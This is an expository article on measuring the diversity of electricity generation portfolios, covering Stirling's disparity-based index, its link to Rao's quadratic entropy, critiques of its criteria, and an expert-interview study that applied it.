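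The Institute for Public Policy Research's scenarios for 2020 are better evidence, because they put all renewable sources in one category and divide fossil fuels into several. The business-as-usual scenario, with 10 per cent renewable power, has an index of 1.02. The other three scenarios have 15 or 25 per cent renewable power and indices between 1.42 and 1.57. Grubb and colleagues attribute the difference more to the smaller share of gas than to the growth of renewable power.

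To set their own categories, they asked whether an interruption to one source would affect another. Wind was hard to classify. They compared wind speeds at 1,770 pairs of sites and found that the correlation was still above 0.5 at a distance of 300 kilometres and around 0.3 at 600. A wind farm in central Scotland is therefore partly independent of one in the Thames Estuary. The index cannot record partial independence, so they had to count the two farms as either one source or two, and they chose one.

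How they classified gas mattered more. They tried counting pipeline gas and liquefied gas, which arrives by ship, as separate sources that each met half of the demand for gas from 2020. This raised measured diversity most in the scenarios without a carbon limit, which used the most gas. The low-carbon scenarios were still more diverse, as in the main finding, but by considerably less.

### What happens when an option is relabelled

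The problem is clearest when the new categories make no real distinction at all. Suppose coal, gas and wind each supply a third of a country's electricity, so the Shannon index is 1.10. An analyst then relabels the coal plants as "northern coal" and "southern coal", each with a sixth of supply, although the plants are identical and burn coal from the same mine. The index becomes

2 × (1/6 × 1.79) + 2 × (1/3 × 1.10) = 1.33

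If one of three options with equal shares is reclassified as two equal options, the option count rises from three to four and the Herfindahl index falls from 0.33 to 0.28, even though nobody has built or closed a power station. Choosing another index does not help, because both measures change with the classification.

Relabelling also changes which portfolio is best. In the earlier example with scores of 3, 2 and 1, the worst option received 9 per cent when δ was 1. If its supporters present it as two options that each score 1, the two together receive 17 per cent, and the better options receive less.

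How energy sources are classified could matter a great deal for policy. Grubb and colleagues suggested a "concentration charge" on electricity, proportional to the square of each source's share. The rate for a source that supplied half the country's electricity would be four times the rate for one that supplied a quarter. If gas supplied half, the gas industry could cut its rate by three-quarters by persuading the regulator to count pipeline gas and liquefied gas as separate sources, each supplying a quarter.

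Analysts could agree on a standard list, such as coal, oil, gas, nuclear and renewables, but any of these categories could be divided further. Stirling notes that studies of the future often divide renewables into wind, solar, tidal and so on. In 1996 he tried cluster analysis, a family of statistical techniques that group options by their similarity on a list of features. This makes the basis for the categories explicit, although people can still disagree about which features to include, how to weight them and how finely to divide the resulting groups.

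Even with perfect categories, variety and balance would not be enough to measure diversity. Stirling compares two systems. The first has 10 per cent wind, 60 per cent coal and 30 per cent oil, and the second has 30 per cent wind, 60 per cent coal and 10 per cent oil. Because both contain the same three shares, they have the same Shannon index (0.90) and the same Herfindahl index (0.46). But coal and oil plants have much more in common with each other than with wind farms, so the second system is more diverse.

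Stirling acknowledged that this was a serious criticism of his earlier work, and that it had occurred to him only after he finished it. Adding disparity to the index also deals with relabelling. If coal is split into two identical options, the disparity between them is zero, so that pair adds nothing to the total.

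## Disparity and the combined diversity formula

To include disparity in a diversity index, a planner needs a number for how different each pair of options is. In 1998, Stirling proposed treating options as points in a space and measuring the distances between them.

### Placing options in a space

The planner first chooses disparity attributes, the features on which she will compare the options. She rates each option on every attribute, for example from 0 to 1, and gives each attribute a weight for how much it matters to her. Each attribute becomes one axis of a "disparity space", and an option's weighted ratings are its coordinates. The disparity between two options is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their points. If x and y are the two options' ratings on an attribute and w is its weight, the distance is

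d = √(Σ (w(x − y))²)

where the sum runs over all the attributes.

Stirling's 2007 paper includes illustrative data for 29 electricity options and 20 attributes. The heaviest weight, 48, goes to whether an option is centralised, and the next, 24, to whether it uses fossil fuel. The others weigh between 6 and 12 and cover such things as the kind of engineering and regulation an option needs. Existing coal and gas plants have the same ratings on 16 attributes, including the two heaviest. They differ by half a point on three attributes with a weight of 12 and one with a weight of 9, so the distance between them is

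√(6² + 6² + 6² + 4.5²) = 11.3

Existing wind farms are a distance of 58.2 from coal and 59.3 from gas. Dividing all three distances by the largest and rounding gives a distance of 0.2 between coal and gas, and 1 between wind and each of them.

These distances depend heavily on the weights. Centralisation accounts for about two-thirds of the squared distance between coal and wind. If a planner drops centralisation as irrelevant, the distance between coal and gas rises from about a fifth to about a third of the largest distance.

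Disparity can be measured by scoring options on weighted attributes, much as planners already appraise performance, but Stirling warns against using the same scores for both. If two plants were identical except that one cost far more, they would then count as different, and the portfolio would be rated more diverse because one plant was expensive.

Many attributes are also hard to put on a numerical scale. A plant either needs nuclear engineering or does not, and people may be able to rank the visual effects of several plants without saying how far apart they are. Stirling cites a warning from Bradshaw, a pharmaceutical researcher, that straight-line distances calculated from such data are seldom meaningful. He replies that performance appraisals already have to turn such features into scores. This is a fair defence, but it means that a disparity of 0.2 summarises someone's judgements, unlike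 a measured distance in kilometres.

### Why technologies do not fit a family tree

The economist Martin Weitzman had published a different measure in 1992, mainly for species conservation. As Stirling describes it, the calculation removes one option from a set, records its distance to the nearest option left, and repeats this until only one option remains. It then adds up the recorded distances. Weitzman's measure is the largest total from any order of removal. For coal, gas and wind, removing coal first adds 0.2, its distance to gas, and removing gas next adds 1, its distance to wind. The total is 1.2, and every other order gives the same total.

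The order makes no difference here because these three distances fit a family tree. In the kind of tree Weitzman used, two species that separated recently are close together and equally far from a third species whose line branched off earlier. Among any three species, the two largest distances are therefore equal. Mathematicians call such distances "ultrametric".

A biomass plant can be an exception to this pattern. It burns fuel like a coal plant, but the fuel is renewable. Suppose it lies midway between coal and wind, 0.5 from each. The two largest distances among the three are then unequal, at 1 and 0.5, so no such tree fits them. The total is 1.5 if biomass is removed first and 1 if coal is removed first.

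Weitzman accepted that real distances are rarely ultrametric and proposed finding the tree that fits them best. Stirling thinks a tree is a poor model for technologies. Branches of the animal family tree do not rejoin, but engineers combine technologies and borrow from unrelated ones. A combined-cycle gas plant, for example, joins a gas turbine to a steam turbine. The tree also requires differences to accumulate at the same rate along every branch, which many conservation biologists doubt even for species.

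Stirling prefers ordinary Euclidean space because it imposes fewer restrictions. He also suggests that the choice of geometry matters little, since changing the weights has a similar effect. The biomass plant is a counterexample. If its rating is halfway between those of coal and wind on every attribute, it stays halfway whatever the weights, so no weights that still separate coal from wind will make these distances fit a tree.

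One of his other objections is now much weaker. Solow, Polasky and Broadus reported in 1993 that Weitzman's measure was effectively impossible to calculate for 14 species of crane. But 14 species form only 16,384 subsets, and a modern computer can work through them quickly by storing the answer for each subset and reusing it for larger ones.

The more serious problem for a planner is that Weitzman's measure, like a simple count of options, ignores each option's share. Solow and Polasky's 1994 measure also uses the distances between species and ignores how common each species is. Such measures give the same value whether a species has a thriving population or a single surviving animal.

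### The formula

Stirling diversity, D, includes both distances and shares. For each pair of options, multiply the disparity by the two shares, and then add up the results:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

The sum counts each pair once, so n options give (n² − n)/2 terms. Stirling calls this a sum over the "half-matrix", because a full table of distances lists every pair twice, once in each direction. Some writers sum over the whole table, which doubles the result. If coal, gas and wind have equal shares, each product of two shares is 1/9 and

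D = (0.2 + 1 + 1)/9 = 0.244

The two mixes of wind, coal and oil that had the same score on Stirling's earlier index have different values of D. If the disparity is 0.2 between coal and oil and 1 between wind and each of them, D is 0.126 for the mix with 10 per cent wind and 30 per cent oil, and 0.222 for the mix with 30 per cent wind and 10 per cent oil.

Balance can also outweigh disparity in D. Stirling argues that a system that gets 90 per cent of its supply from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than an even mix of three more similar ones. If the sources in the first system are all 1 apart and the two smaller ones supply 5 per cent each, its D is 0.093. Three sources with equal shares have a higher D if they are all at least 0.28 apart.

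### Rao's earlier discovery

The statistician C. Radhakrishna Rao had already published essentially the same measure in a 1982 journal article. *Diversity and Dissimilarity Coefficients* (Rao, 1980), a technical report with the same title, defined the diversity of a population as the average difference between two individuals drawn at random. For electricity, this is the average difference between the sources of two units of power drawn at random. Rao's average includes each pair of options in both orders, so it equals 2D, which is 0.489 for equal shares of coal, gas and wind.

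Rao wanted to compare populations as well as describe them. His measure splits the diversity of a mixed population into the average diversity within groups and the difference between them. Suppose one country generates half its electricity from coal and half from gas, while another generates the same amount from wind alone. Their diversities on Rao's scale are 0.1 and 0, so the average within countries is 0.05. The combined system has a diversity of 0.525, so the difference between the countries contributes 0.475. Geneticists use such splits to measure how much genetic diversity lies between populations.

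Stirling acknowledges Rao's priority in an endnote, where he writes that his colleague Ismael Rafols told him about a recent discussion of Rao's work after the journal had accepted Stirling's paper. In 1998 he had said that he also had the idea before he knew of the distance measures by Weitzman and by Solow and his colleagues. The combination may be older still. In *Diversity in a fuzzy world*, Ricotta, Campagner and colleagues point to another early index that took account of differences between species, from a 1971 paper by Hendrickson and Ehrlich. They also credit Izsák and Papp with first proposing, in 1995, to use Rao's measure for functional diversity, meaning differences in the traits that affect how species live.

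Anyone using D can draw on extensive research by ecologists, because Rao proposed the measure before Stirling did. Ricotta and colleagues consider its theoretical foundation the strongest of any index of functional diversity. Some of the ecological research is also relevant to the properties Stirling claimed for the formula.

### Testing the ten criteria

Stirling lists ten criteria for a general measure of diversity and says that D readily satisfies the first seven. The table applies them to coal, gas and wind. Shares are equal and distances are those given above, unless the table states other values.

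| Criterion | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaling of variety | A single option gives 0 | All coal gives 0, because there are no pairs |
| 2. Monotonicity of variety | More options give a higher value, if shares are equal and options equally disparate | At a distance of 1, two options give 0.25, three give 0.333 and four give 0.375 |
| 3. Monotonicity of balance | More even shares give a higher value, with the maximum at equal shares | Fails: equal shares give 0.244, but 25% coal, 25% gas and 50% wind give 0.263 |
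| 4. Monotonicity of disparity | Greater total disparity gives a higher value | Moving coal and gas from 0.2 to 0.4 apart raises D to 0.267 |
| 5. Scaling of disparity | Identical options give 0 | If all distances are 0, D is 0 |
| 6. Open accommodation | The measure accepts any view of how options differ | A planner who puts coal and gas 0.6 apart gets 0.289 |
| 7. Insensitivity to partitioning | Reclassifying the same options changes nothing | Splitting coal into two identical halves leaves D at 0.244 |
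| 8. Parsimony of form | The formula is no more complicated than necessary | A matter of judgement, but D is very simple |
| 9. Explicit aggregation | Users can set the weights on variety, balance and disparity | Requires a more general formula |
| 10. Ready articulation | Users can combine diversity with other considerations | A planner can add a multiple of D to a performance score |

The third criterion fails because coal and gas partly duplicate each other, so giving wind more than an equal share raises D. D is highest with about 26 per cent each for coal and gas and 47 per cent for wind. With Euclidean distances, equal shares give the highest D only if every option has the same total distance to the others, as equally disparate options do. In the example, the totals are 1.2 each for coal and gas and 2 for wind.

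Stirling partly recognised this in 1998, when he noted that the most diverse portfolio need not have equal shares once disparity is included. Yet both papers list the criterion among those the formula satisfies.

The problem lies in the third criterion, which conflicts with the seventh. Suppose coal, gas and wind are equally disparate, so that D is highest when each has a third. An analyst then divides coal into two identical categories. Under the third criterion, D should now be highest when each of the four categories has a quarter, which gives coal half the total. Under the seventh, the division should change nothing, so coal should still have a third. No measure can satisfy both criteria in general, and only the seventh prevents an industry from gaining by relabelling its plants.

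A result in Rao's report also suggests that requiring a diversity measure to reach its maximum at equal shares could mean ignoring disparity. Rao looked for measures that meet this requirement and treat all the options symmetrically. Under some further technical conditions, only one kind remained, which is based on 1 minus the Herfindahl index and takes no account of disparity.

The second criterion holds only because it is limited to equally disparate options. A system split evenly between coal and wind has a D of 0.25. Adding the biomass plant that lies midway between them, and giving each of the three a third, lowers D to 0.222. D is highest when biomass has no share. *Rao's quadratic entropy as a measure of functional diversity* reports the same effect with real species, where the measure can fall when the number of species rises and the mix with the highest value often leaves some species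 out.

This matters because Stirling's main purpose is to protect against surprises. A biomass plant may resemble both coal plants and wind farms, but it could keep working if one event stopped coal deliveries and another damaged the wind turbines. A planner should therefore not drop an option just because the portfolio with the highest D excludes it.

The fourth criterion needs a qualification when shares are unequal, because D gives more weight to distances between options with large shares. In the mix with 25 per cent coal, 25 per cent gas and 50 per cent wind, if the distance between coal and gas rises by 0.2 and the distance between coal and wind falls by 0.15, the sum of the distances rises but D falls from 0.263 to 0.256. D is certain not to fall only if no distance falls.

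Scaling the distances can undo some of these properties. Stirling suggested in 1998 that the best approach might be to divide every distance by their sum. This is harmless when comparing different shares of the same options. But splitting coal into two identical halves raises the sum from 2.2 to 3.4, so the rescaled D falls from 0.111 to 0.072. To keep the protection against relabelling, an analyst has to use one fixed scale for all the systems she compares.

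Stirling also said in 1998 that his criteria did not seem to single out one formula, and he invited mathematicians to correct him. He was right that they do not, because replacing every distance with its square root produces a different measure that passes and fails the same tests. The main argument for D over such alternatives is its simplicity.

### Adjusting the formula with exponents

To meet the ninth criterion, Stirling adds two exponents:

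Δ = Σ (dᵢⱼ)^α (pᵢ pⱼ)^β

The exponent α controls how much the size of the disparities matters, and β does the same for the shares. Setting each exponent to 0 or 1 gives four cases, which Stirling associates with variety, balance, disparity and overall diversity.

| α | β | Stirling's label | Equal shares | 25% coal, 25% gas, 50% wind | Equal shares, coal split into identical halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
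| 0 | 0 | Variety | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | Balance | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.361 |
| 1 | 0 | Disparity | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 1 | Diversity (D) | 0.244 | 0.263 | 0.244 |

With both exponents at 0, every pair counts as 1, so the formula gives the number of pairs. Setting only α to 0 treats all options as equally disparate, even identical ones, and gives (1 − H)/2, where H is the Herfindahl index. Setting only β to 0 adds up the distances between options, regardless of their shares.

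The labels "balance" and "disparity" are misleading because both cases also rise with the number of options. Stirling's table describes them more accurately as "balance-weighted variety" and "disparity-weighted variety". Loet Leydesdorff's later objection to the measure is related to this difficulty in separating the properties. D is the only one of the four cases that does not change when an analyst splits coal into identical halves.

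Values of α between 0 and 1 reduce the importance of large differences in disparity. Solow, Polasky and Broadus had similarly proposed in 1993 raising distances to a power to give the number of species more weight. The choice of α can change which system counts as more diverse. With β at 1, the mix that is half wind has a higher value than equal shares when α is 1, but a lower value when α is below about 0.35. The ten criteria do not determine which α is right.

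### Are three properties enough?

Stirling found no obvious candidate for a fourth general property of diversity. Different fields had emphasised different properties, often because of the data they had. Ecologists usually know which species they are counting, so they have concentrated on variety and balance. Palaeontologists rarely know how common extinct species were, so they have paid more attention to disparity.

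In a footnote to the 1998 paper, Stirling considers several additions. The ecologist Pielou preferred some measures that rise with the total number of individuals. Stirling replies that electricity has no natural counterpart to an individual organism, and that economists can consider scale separately. Another ecologist, Myers, proposed including features such as food webs and the stages by which ecosystems develop. Stirling regards these as important properties of an ecosystem, but distinct from its diversity.

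The strongest candidate is the archaeologist Cowgill's proposal to include how much objects within one category vary. This would matter when comparing two countries that each get a third of their electricity from nuclear power, one with a single reactor design and the other with five. If "nuclear" is one option, D does not reflect the difference. But an analyst can treat each design as a separate option and assign small distances between them, so variation within a category becomes disparity between narrower ones. Stirling says that Cowgill's properties might be aspects of disparity, and this example supports that suggestion.

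The same reasoning suggests that D does not need variety as a separate property. Stirling observes that counting options requires first deciding which differences make them separate. One of his examples compares a system of "lignite, brown coal, oil and gas" with one of coal, nuclear and renewable energy. Lignite and brown coal are usually two names for the same fuel, so his list seems to count one option twice. D corrects such a mistake if the analyst sets the distance between the two to zero. The formula uses only shares and distances, so the number of options has no separate effect.

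Variety is still a useful word for describing a portfolio, and a planner may care about the number of options for other reasons, such as the cost of maintaining many kinds of equipment. But the planner has to consider these reasons separately from D.

### A heuristic for comparing perspectives

Stirling presents the formula as a heuristic, meaning a tool for exploring how conclusions depend on assumptions. He thinks no single index can be definitive, because people can reasonably disagree about which differences matter and how to weigh the three properties. Once someone has made those judgements, D works as an index of diversity from their perspective. Others can repeat the calculation with their own judgements and see where their conclusions differ.

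Some conclusions hold across many perspectives. Suppose a country that uses only coal plans to replace half of it. D rises from 0 to 0.05 if gas replaces it, and to 0.25 if wind does. Everyone who thinks wind differs more from coal than gas does will agree that wind adds more diversity, whatever exact distances they assign and for any α above 0.

The comparison between equal shares and the half-wind mix is much less secure. With α at 1, the half-wind mix is more diverse if the disparity between coal and gas is 0.2, but equal shares are more diverse if that disparity is above about 0.57. Reporting only one value of D for each mix would hide this change in ranking.

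Ecologists have reached similar views about their own measures. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) uses a parameter like Hill's to set how much rare species matter, and treats its different values as different viewpoints on what diversity means. Leinster and Cobbold show in *Measuring diversity* that a single formula of this kind can also account for differences between species, and that it then includes Rao's measure.

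Calling D a heuristic acknowledges its limits, but it also makes the method hard to prove wrong. If a result looks odd, the method's defenders can always blame the attributes or the weights. An advocate of gas could also try many sets of attributes and publish the one that puts gas furthest from coal. Choosing the attributes before calculating anything, and publishing results for several perspectives, would make this kind of selection harder.

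Ricotta and colleagues also favour checking whether diversity values correlate with other things that people observe. They agree with the ecologist Molinari that the values are only numbers, whose relevance depends on these correlations. An electricity planner could check whether the attributes would have shown which plants were likely to fail together in past emergencies. The British miners' strikes, for example, are a reason to include dependence on a concentrated workforce. Such a check can expose missing or badly weighted attributes, but the next surprise may affect several plants through a connection that no past emergency revealed.

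## Trading diversity against performance

A planner cannot choose a portfolio by D alone, because D takes no account of what the options cost or how well they work. In his 2007 paper, Stirling therefore adds a multiple of the portfolio's diversity to its average performance:

V = Σ rᵢpᵢ + δ Σ ιᵢⱼ (dᵢⱼ)^α (pᵢpⱼ)^β

Here r is an option's performance. The planner scores the option on criteria such as cost or pollution, and r is the sum of those scores, each multiplied by the weight she gives that criterion. The second sum is the adjustable form of D, with a multiplier ι for pairs of options that help or hinder each other. If the exponents and multipliers are all 1, the objective is Σ rp + δD, which is Stirling's 1994 objective with D in place of the Shannon index.

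### How the best portfolio changes with δ

Suppose gas has a performance score of 10, coal 9 and wind 7. As before, the disparity is 0.2 between coal and gas and 1 between wind and each of them. The table gives the portfolio with the highest V for several diversity weights.

| Diversity weight δ | Coal | Gas | Wind | Average performance | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10.00 | 0 |
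| 5 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 9.40 | 0.160 |
| 10 | 8% | 58% | 34% | 8.89 | 0.234 |
| 20 | 17% | 42% | 41% | 8.61 | 0.256 |
| 40 | 22% | 34% | 44% | 8.46 | 0.261 |

Wind performs worst but enters the portfolio first. In an all-gas system, replacing a little gas with wind loses 3 points of performance per unit of share and gains δ, so the switch is worthwhile once δ exceeds 3. Replacing gas with coal loses only 1 point but gains only 0.2δ, because the two are similar. Coal enters when δ reaches 7. Under the exponential share rule, by contrast, every option has some share whenever δ is above 0.

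Stirling uses the term "diversity premium" for the performance a planner gives up to gain diversity. At a δ of 10, it is 1.11 points. A low δ may mean she is confident in her scores, or that she cares little about the other benefits of diversity. The size of δ also depends on the units, as with the Shannon index.

These portfolios lie on a Pareto frontier. Any portfolio with a higher D has a lower average performance, and any portfolio with a higher average performance has a lower D. In 1998, Stirling illustrated the frontier by generating about 1,300 random mixes of three options and plotting D against performance. He compared the cloud of points to a jellyfish, with one tentacle for each option. The tip of each tentacle is a portfolio with only that option, so its D is 0. The frontier runs along the upper right edge of the cloud, from the most diverse portfolio to the one that performs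 best.

### Doubts about adding the two terms

In 1998 Stirling saw no strong reason to add diversity to performance rather than multiply the two, and he did not think the habit of adding in cost-benefit analysis justified it. He was also uneasy about using a single number, δ, to convert diversity into performance. He therefore preferred to show decision makers the whole frontier, which requires neither assumption. He nevertheless returned to the sum in the 2007 paper.

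Maximizing the sum usually finds the whole frontier. If a planner mixes two portfolios half and half, the mixture's performance is the average of theirs, and with straight-line distances its D is at least the average of theirs. The frontier therefore has no dents, and the planner can trace all of it by raising δ from zero. Interaction multipliers and power stations that come only in large units can create dents, and maximizing the sum may then miss some efficient portfolios.

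The form of the objective matters more when a decision-maker has to pick a point on the frontier. If performance and diversity are added, raising D by 0.01 is worth the same amount of performance however well the system performs. If they are multiplied, the same increase is worth more in a system that performs better, and any system with only one option scores zero. A single δ must also cover all four benefits that Stirling claims for diversity, although someone worried about fuel supplies may care about different disparities from someone worried about lock-in.

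*A data envelopment analysis based evaluation of sustainable energy generation portfolio scenarios* (2024) offers some evidence that the choice between adding and multiplying has practical effects, although it concerns how to combine the sustainability criteria themselves. Several alternatives to adding, including multiplication, produced portfolios with more renewable and clean energy. The researchers favoured these methods because the rankings fitted their sustainability goals better. That is weak support, since someone with different goals could defend adding the same way.

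### Limits, tranches and interactions

Without further limits, the calculation may produce a portfolio with more of an option than a country could build. Planners therefore set a maximum share for each option, and can set a joint maximum for a group, such as all weather-dependent sources.

Analysts can also divide an option into tranches with different costs. In the illustrative data for his 2007 paper, Stirling allows new nuclear plants at existing sites to supply up to 20 per cent of electricity with a cost score of 0.8, where a higher score means a cheaper plant. A further 20 per cent from existing sites scores 0.7, and up to 40 per cent from new sites scores 0.6. If the tranches are otherwise identical, the calculation uses all of the cheapest before moving to the next. Dividing an option does not inflate the diversity index, D. The same data include scores on nine performance criteria,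 but eight have a weight of zero, so performance in this example means only engineering cost.

The multipliers represent interactions between options. Gas turbines can change their output quickly to compensate for changes in the wind, so Stirling gives gas and wind a multiplier above 1. Nuclear reactors adjust slowly, so nuclear and wind have a multiplier below 1. His 1998 illustration uses 4/3 for helpful pairs and 2/3 for unhelpful ones. With the same shares and disparity, gas and wind would contribute twice as much as nuclear and wind. In the example above, a multiplier of 4/3 for gas and wind raises wind's best share from 20 to 27.5 per cent when δ is 5.

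Placing the multipliers inside the diversity term is a mistake, or at least a crude shortcut. They have no effect when δ is 0, even though a gas plant that compensates for calm weather is just as useful to a planner who places no value on diversity. They also have no effect on two options with a disparity of zero. A separate term for interactions would avoid both problems. According to the 2007 paper, most multipliers are likely to be very close to 1, which would limit the error, but the 1998 multipliers differ from 1 by a third.

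### The 1998 illustration for British electricity

Stirling tried the whole procedure on ten options: coal, oil, gas, nuclear, wind, hydro, solar, biomass and waste, geothermal, and tidal and wave power. He scored them on cost, environmental effects, security of supply, economic development and industrial merit, giving cost the highest weight. The disparity attributes were plant size, fuel, technology, political popularity and how easily the option fits into the existing system. Plant size and fuel had the highest weights. He rated both performance and the weights as low, medium or high, and converted these ratings to 1, 2 and 4.

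On these figures, wind has a weighted score of 32, gas 28, coal 24, oil 15 and nuclear 13. Gas could supply the whole system and nuclear up to 75 per cent of it, while wind could supply at most 7 per cent and no renewable source more than 12 per cent. The renewable limits covered only the best sites.

No portfolio on the frontier had more nuclear power than total renewable power. Nuclear appeared only in portfolios where hydro, wind and biomass had reached their limits. Stirling said that the same inputs, if they had come from a full consultation, would favour building up renewable power over maintaining the nuclear option, even for people who valued diversity highly. Because the inputs were hypothetical, he drew no conclusions about British policy.

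The inputs explain much of this result. Nuclear power has the lowest performance score, and the coding of disparity also puts it at a disadvantage. Stirling suggests coding fossil fuels as 1, nuclear as 0 and renewable sources as −1, which places nuclear power halfway between the other two on one of the most important attributes. Uranium does not lie between coal and wind in any obvious sense. If he had kept the distance between fossil and renewable sources but treated all three kinds of fuel as equally different, nuclear power would have been twice as far from the others on this attribute.

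The printed inputs for solar power also seem to contain an error. They give it the highest score on every criterion, including cost, so the calculation should use solar up to its limit before anything else. Yet Stirling writes that there is little reason to add much solar until hydro, wind, biomass and waste have reached their limits.

He then ran the calculation for 81 combinations of weights on cost, air pollution, land use, radioactive pollution and diversity. When diversity had no weight, each option made up the entire system under at least one combination. Fossil fuels dominated only if cost mattered much more than the environment, or if the weights on air pollution and diversity were both low. Renewable sources dominated as many portfolios as fossil fuels did, although renewables supplied less than 3 per cent of British electricity at the time. But Stirling chose the combinations himself,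 so these counts don't measure how many people hold each view. They are more useful for showing what someone would have to believe to defend a particular mix.

### Why intermediate options disappear

An option that performs well can lose its place in the portfolio as the diversity weight rises. To see why, suppose three options lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2. The middle option has a performance score of r and the outer two score 0. If the middle option's share is m, the outer two should split the rest equally, with (1 − m)/2 each. The middle option is 1 away from each of the others, which are 2 apart, so

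D = m(1 − m) + 2 × ((1 − m)/2)² = (1 − m²)/2

and the planner's objective is

V = rm + δ(1 − m²)/2

When the middle option has share m, moving a small amount of share to it changes V by r − δm per unit. This is positive until m reaches r/δ, so the best share is r/δ when r is below δ. When r is δ or more, the best portfolio contains only the middle option.

Squaring the distances makes the effect more abrupt. The outer options are then 4 apart instead of 2, and D simplifies to 1 − m. The objective becomes rm + δ(1 − m), so the best portfolio consists entirely of the middle option when δ is below r and excludes it when δ is above r.

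| Diversity weight δ, with r = 1 | Middle option's share, straight-line distances | Middle option's share, squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 0% |

An option's share can also fall to zero without any squaring if the options do not lie on a line. Suppose three options form the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and a fourth lies in the centre, 0.58 from each corner. If only the central option has a performance advantage, r, its share falls to zero once δ exceeds about 11r.

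In each case, dividing the intermediate option's share among the outer options raises D, as it did with the biomass plant midway between coal and wind.

### Nine experts in Britain and Japan

For the first empirical test of the method, Yoshizawa and colleagues interviewed four British and five Japanese energy experts in late 2007. The experts included academics, senior people from energy companies and research institutes, and a Japanese ministry official. Each interview lasted one to three hours.

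The experts started from a common list of generating options and could add to it. They chose their own criteria and gave every option a pessimistic and an optimistic score on each one. If a criterion was a matter of principle, such as a limit on the worst acceptable accident, they could rule options out instead of scoring them. They set the weights by comparing how much it mattered to move from the worst option to the best on each criterion.

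The interviewer then entered the results into a second program, which charted the best portfolios for a range of diversity weights, with both exponents set to 1. The program also drew a tree diagram showing which options were most alike. The experts could respond by limiting an option's share, adding disparity attributes or specifying interactions. If time allowed, they could also test how the portfolios changed with the inputs.

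By default, the program calculated disparities from the performance scores. It first divided each option's scores by their total, so that an option would not count as different merely because it was better overall. For example, a plant scoring 0.8 on cost and 0.4 on safety has the same profile as one scoring 0.4 and 0.2, so the disparity between them is zero.

This adjustment only partly avoids the problem that Stirling warned about in 1998. Suppose two identical plants score 0.8 on both cost and safety, and one then becomes more expensive, so its cost score falls to 0.4. Its profile is now one-third cost and two-thirds safety, while the other's is still half and half. The program would count them as different because of their prices. It would also give a wind farm and a solar farm with the same scores a disparity of zero, although one stops in calm weather and the other at night.

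The experts could have corrected this by adding attributes unrelated to performance, but they seldom did. Many found it hard to distinguish between describing how options differ and judging how well they perform.

### When good options left the portfolio

A British academic economist rated wind and hydro as the best options, but gas and coal with carbon capture dominated the economist's portfolios at low diversity weights because the better options had strict limits. As the weight rose, biomass, ordinary coal, nuclear and offshore wave power entered, while wind and tidal stream power shrank and eventually disappeared. Wave, geothermal and solar power replaced wind and tidal stream power, despite performing worse, because they differed from fossil fuels in much the same ways but more strongly.

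Other experts had similar results and did not always accept them. Two Japanese experts questioned why liquefied natural gas had dropped out at high diversity weights, since they thought it was quite different from oil. Another was surprised that natural gas never entered the portfolio.

Yoshizawa and colleagues say these results come from incomplete descriptions of the options, and that adding attributes would bring the missing options back. They may be right, but elsewhere they say that extra attributes usually have little effect on the disparities. An expert who keeps adding attributes until a favourite option returns also learns less, because the result will match what they already believed.

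Their program used squared distances, which may also have contributed to the problem. In the example with three options on a line, suppose an extra attribute moves the middle option a distance h away from the line. With straight-line distances, any h above 0 gives it a share in the most diverse portfolio. With squared distances, h has to be greater than 1, the middle option's original distance from each of the others, so the experts would have needed a much larger difference to bring an option back.

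When diversity had little weight, the performance scores given by a senior executive at a British electricity company led to a portfolio of 95 per cent nuclear power and 5 per cent fuel cells. The executive had rated nuclear power far above every other option and set no limit on it that would have prevented this. The researchers admit that such a system is unrealistic, and say that a longer exercise would have prompted the executive to add limits.

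Limits on each option's share can also determine nearly the whole portfolio. The Japanese official chose maximum shares that added up to almost 100 per cent. Since the shares in a portfolio must add up to 100 per cent, every option had to be close to its maximum, and the diversity weight had little effect.

### How much the experts disagreed

Yoshizawa and colleagues conclude that results usually differed more between experts than any one expert's results changed when the inputs were varied widely. One test varied the weight on a criterion from about a third of the expert's chosen value to about three times it. If they are right, a single expert's sensitivity analysis will understate how much the best portfolio depends on which expert a government asks.

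The evidence is suggestive but limited. The paper illustrates the test only for the British economist, and the comparison relies on looking at charts, with no measure of the distance between portfolios. The economist's results also changed considerably with the weight on cost. Among portfolios that gave priority to performance, coal with carbon capture dominated when the weight was low, and gas dominated when it was high. The experts also set different limits and sometimes added different options, so their portfolios could differ even where they agreed about performance.

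A statistical comparison separated the British experts from the Japanese ones fairly clearly. British portfolios tended to contain more gas and wind, and Japanese ones more coal, nuclear and hydro. The researchers suggest that the countries' resources explain much of this, and culture perhaps some of it. Differences in how the two groups did the exercise may also have contributed. The Japanese experts worked much faster, and three of the five used six criteria or fewer, while the British used between seven and fourteen. Because disparities were based on performance scores, using fewer criteria also left fewer ways for options to differ.

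In one respect, the portfolios became more alike as the diversity weight rose. The researchers see this as some support for Stirling's claim that diversity can accommodate people with different values. But the method makes some convergence likely whatever the experts think, because a higher diversity weight reduces the influence of the performance scores they gave. A better test would be to ask the experts whether they would accept one another's diverse portfolios.

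At the last point in this comparison, performance and diversity contributed equally to V. The position of that point depends on where the performance scale starts, so it is a less natural compromise than it seems. Adding 10 to every option's score leaves the best portfolio for each δ unchanged but changes the δ at which the two contributions are equal.

In all nine experts' tree diagrams, renewable sources differed from one another at least as much as coal, oil and gas did. An official statistic that counts the fossil fuels separately but puts all renewable sources into one category would therefore understate the diversity that renewable power adds. These disparities came from performance scores, so they partly reflect differences in cost and other aspects of performance. They are still a good reason to check how similar renewable sources are before treating them as one option.

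Nine people are too few to represent energy experts in either country, as the researchers repeatedly acknowledge. The study shows that busy specialists can complete the demanding procedure. It does not test whether the recommended portfolios perform better when surprises occur, which would require comparing them with other portfolios after an unexpected event.

### Later applications in energy

Yoshizawa, Stirling and colleagues (2011) gave a further account, with an illustrative application, in *Multicriteria Diversity Analysis*, a chapter in an energy handbook. Shmelev and Van Den Bergh (2016) took up parts of the approach in *Optimal diversity of renewable energy alternatives under multiple criteria*, which compared combinations of renewable technologies for Britain. They considered the value of diversity alongside environmental, social and economic criteria, along with each technology's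 potential for innovation and learning. They looked only at renewable sources, so differences among renewables became part of the decision.

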